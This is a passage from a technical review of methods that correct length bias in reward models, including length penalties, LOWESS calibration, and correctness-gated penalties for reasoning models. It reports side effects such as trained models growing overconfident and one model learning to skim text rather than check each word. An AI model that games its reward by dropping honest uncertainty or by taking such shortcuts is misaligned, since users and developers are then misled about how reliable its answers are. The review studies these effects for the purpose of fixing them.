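| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
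| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but with the strongest penalty the models were wrong more often and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty must be the cause. Sycophancy, measured by how often a model abandons its answer when the user objects, did not change significantly.

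A plausible reason for confidence to rise is that dropping phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduces the length penalty and also tends to raise the reward model's own score. In *One Bias After Another*, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

Even so, the experiment is weak evidence that the bias moved from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that 0.19 increase comes from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. A harsh penalty could have made the answers worse in some other way, although the steady MMLU scores make a general loss of ability less likely.

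The penalty was harsh. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a response that is 100 tokens longer needs a lead of more than 8 points to win, which corresponds to a preference of more than 99.97% in the Bradley-Terry model. Skywork-Llama-8B also had little length bias to correct, and it already penalized verbose math solutions. The researchers chose the penalty by hand instead of fitting it to a measured bias. The result is a reason to be wary of fixed penalties, but it doesn't show that a well-fitted correction would do the same harm.

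The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the TriviaQA accuracy of 0.41 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment covers only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts. Responses were also limited to 256 tokens during training, which left the unpenalized models little room to become verbose.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but an earlier experiment that Lamparth and colleagues discuss suggests a similar conclusion. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the length penalty from Prasann Singhal's 2023 study to three larger models, and the models' win rates still declined late in training. The remaining problem was excessive refusals, which a length penalty doesn't address. However, they showed this only with examples and didn't compare refusals with and without the penalty.

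### LOWESS calibration in best-of-n selection

LOWESS calibration, which subtracts a smoothed curve of reward against length, did well in the 2024 tests by Huang and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. They generated 64 responses to each prompt with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then selected the one each reward model scored highest, with and without the calibration. They fitted the curve on separate prompts.

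On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a clear success. The correlations within prompts were another matter. In the table, the win rate is how often a judge, adjusted for length, preferred the calibrated pick to the original one:

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, math | Accuracy of picks, math |
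|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 to 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 to 0.015 | 32.8% to 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 to −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 to 0.146 | 71.5% to 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 to −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 to 0.112 | 68.3% to 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 to −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 to 0.134 | 71.9% to 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 to −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 to 0.074 | 65.8% to 66.2% |

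After calibration, all four newer reward models' scores correlated negatively with response length on AlpacaEval. Three had started with a positive correlation, and the AllenAI model, which already favored short responses, favored them more strongly. On math problems, the calibration shifted the same four models toward long responses.

The opposite results probably come from differences between prompts, which a curve fitted across prompts can include in its estimate of length bias. Answers to open-ended prompts that need long answers may also score higher, so the calibration penalizes length. In mathematics, hard problems tend to have longer solutions that are more often wrong, so the calibration favors length.

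The effect on the picks was mostly small. On AlpacaEval, two reward models made significantly worse picks with the calibration, two made slightly but significantly better ones, and one showed no clear change. The AllenAI model had the largest loss, 3.6 points of accuracy in math. These results don't contradict the gains that Huang and colleagues found with DPO. The reward models in that work probably did favor long answers, so a curve fitted across prompts at least adjusted scores in the right direction.

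The re-test involved no training, although Lamparth and colleagues present it as an example of the gap between benchmarks and training. The problem was the choice of measure. It showed up in the within-prompt correlation on a fixed set of responses, so a developer could have found it with little effort before any training run.

The re-test also favored a method by some of the same researchers, which removes a verbosity direction from inside the reward model. On AlpacaEval, that method moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five reward models. It brought the AllenAI model's correlation almost exactly to zero but made its picks worse, and by more than LOWESS did, so a correlation near zero doesn't guarantee better picks. The researchers used LOWESS only at full strength, and a weaker version might have avoided some of the overcorrection.

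### What 30 published corrections had measured

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from reward models or preference training, many of them aimed at length. None had reported enough evidence to establish that a correction improved answers without shifting another irrelevant feature:

- Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. For two of these, LOWESS calibration and the verbosity direction, the evidence comes from the re-test.
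- Twelve improved results in best-of-n selection or after training but didn't track enough other features. *ODIN* and FiMi-RM are in this group.
- Thirteen didn't measure the effect of the correction on the quality of a model's answers, or didn't separate it from other changes.

A correction that misses this demanding standard hasn't necessarily failed. FiMi-RM, for example, raised length-controlled win rates with shorter answers in all seven settings its developers reported, including reinforcement learning with GRPO. But according to the survey, an improved win rate could hide a change in something nobody measured. None of the 30 methods' developers had checked the confidence of the resulting answers.

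Overcorrecting for length can make the trained model worse. Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced the preference data so that longer responses no longer won more often, then trained a language model on the resulting reward. Reinforcement learning shortened its answers from 198 tokens to 125, and it won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%. Their own method did better by still rewarding length on prompts that call for a long answer. It won 37% of comparisons with an ordinary RLHF model and lost 28%, and its answers were about 13% shorter.

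### Penalizing length only when the answer is correct

Developers of reasoning models often penalize length to save computing time. They aren't trying to remove length bias, but they have learned a lot about how a length penalty behaves during training.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, reproduced a length penalty that Kimi's developers had used late in training, but applied it from the start. Responses quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell. The penalty could cut a wrong answer's reward by up to half a point for being long. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so the model learns to stop sooner.

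GRPO makes this worse because it divides reward differences within a group by their standard deviation. When all the answers in a group are wrong, a tiny length penalty can have as much influence as the difference between right and wrong. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) identifies this normalization as a cause of collapse. Training for *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent, avoids the problem by penalizing length only in successful attempts and discarding groups in which every attempt had the same result before the penalty.

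The method that Yuan and colleagues propose has three conditions:

1. Only correct answers can lose points for length.
2. A correct answer loses points only if it exceeds the shortest correct answer to the same problem by more than a set margin, which was 200 tokens in their logic experiment.
3. The penalty applies only while accuracy on the current batch is close to the best so far, within 5 percentage points in the logic experiment.

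Suppose the correct answers to a problem have 500, 650 and 1,500 tokens. With a margin of 200 tokens, the first two get the same reward and only the third loses points. The reward therefore doesn't push the model to cut a 650-token solution to 500 tokens and risk an error.

On logic puzzles, the method compared well with other ways of shortening answers:

| Training method | Accuracy | Average length during training | Final length |
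|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi penalty, added in a later stage | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
| Efficient, which scales the reward by length | 68% | 772 | 843 |
| ThinkPrune, which penalizes answers over a limit | 76% | 832 | 793 |
| Three conditions | 93% | 889 | 535 |

In one of the mathematics experiments, the three conditions reduced the average length during training by 33%, while accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.0%. In two other mathematics experiments, they reduced length by 11% and 21%. The large accuracy gain on logic puzzles may therefore be specific to that task.

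Restricting the penalty to correct answers isn't always enough. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* finds that training can still collapse as correct answers become too compressed. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance.

A model can also learn shortcuts that its training tasks don't reveal. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a LessWrong post, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with the reward

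$$R=\text{accuracy}\times\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where accuracy is 1 or 0 and $z$ is how many standard deviations an answer's length is from the average for correct answers to the same problem. At $\alpha=0.4$, a correct answer of average length gets 0.8, one that is two standard deviations longer gets about 0.65, and a wrong answer gets 0. A correct answer always beats a wrong one, however long it is.

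The model's mathematics did not get worse, but its accuracy at counting spelling mistakes in a long text fell from 94% to 84%. In half of the failures, it had skimmed whole paragraphs instead of checking each word. Telling it to work step by step restored the original approach. With about 100 attempts per model, the drop is probably real but not certain. The model also became more likely to acknowledge in its reasoning when a hint in the prompt had changed its answer, which was a welcome side effect.

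These methods need a program that can check whether an answer is correct. For open-ended prompts, a developer could apply the penalty only to responses that a reward model rates highly, but if that model favors long responses, it would bias which ones are penalized. Human labels or a separate checklist of required points would be a safer way to choose them.

Leaving out the length penalty has risks too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), removing it made responses grow without limit, with no matching gain in correctness. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without a penalty, a model's final answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

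### Checks before and during training

A developer can first compare correlations within prompts, which would have exposed the trouble with LOWESS. The next step is to let a language model respond to the corrected score. The following procedure builds on the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues:

1. Run best-of-n selection with the original and corrected rewards, then a short training run with each. Best-of-n selection is cheaper, but it can't reveal responses that the starting model would almost never write. Training runs need several repeats, since even four left a wide margin of error for TriviaQA.
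2. Judge the results with trusted labels or checkable answers. A judge that shares the reward model's preferences would approve of the same mistakes.
3. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, because length may go with different features in their responses.
4. Track stated confidence, sycophancy, refusals and formatting as well as length. Include open-ended factual questions, since multiple-choice scores alone would have missed the damage in the Llama experiment.
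5. Report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction, so that a change in scale doesn't pass for a change in bias.

If quality falls, the developer should try the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. An improvement at any of these settings suggests the full correction was too strong. If none of them helps, the correction is probably removing something that makes answers better.

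A correction that passes can still become outdated as the model's responses change. Some methods for reasoning models already update the pivot during training. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets it to the median length of the correct responses in each new group. Longer responses lose

$$\lambda\times\frac{L-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

where $L_{\text{target}}$ is that median and $\lambda$ acts as the slope. Shorter ones lose nothing. The method then assigns most of the penalty to the reasoning steps that contributed least, which is an attempt to penalize padding more than useful work.

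*LEASH* (2026) instead adjusts the slope, raising the penalty when responses exceed a target length and lowering it when they are shorter. It cut reasoning length by 60% while performance remained competitive. But keeping responses near a target length isn't the same as removing length bias, because the right length may change as the model learns.

To refit a correction for bias, a developer needs new responses from the current model and trusted labels for them. Without labels, the developer has to assume again that quality doesn't depend on length, and the correction would then penalize a model that has learned to write more only when it has more to say. Collecting labels takes time and money, so refitting after each major stage of training is more realistic than refitting after every batch. If average length or another tracked feature changes suddenly between refits, the developer has good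 reason to pause and measure the slope again.
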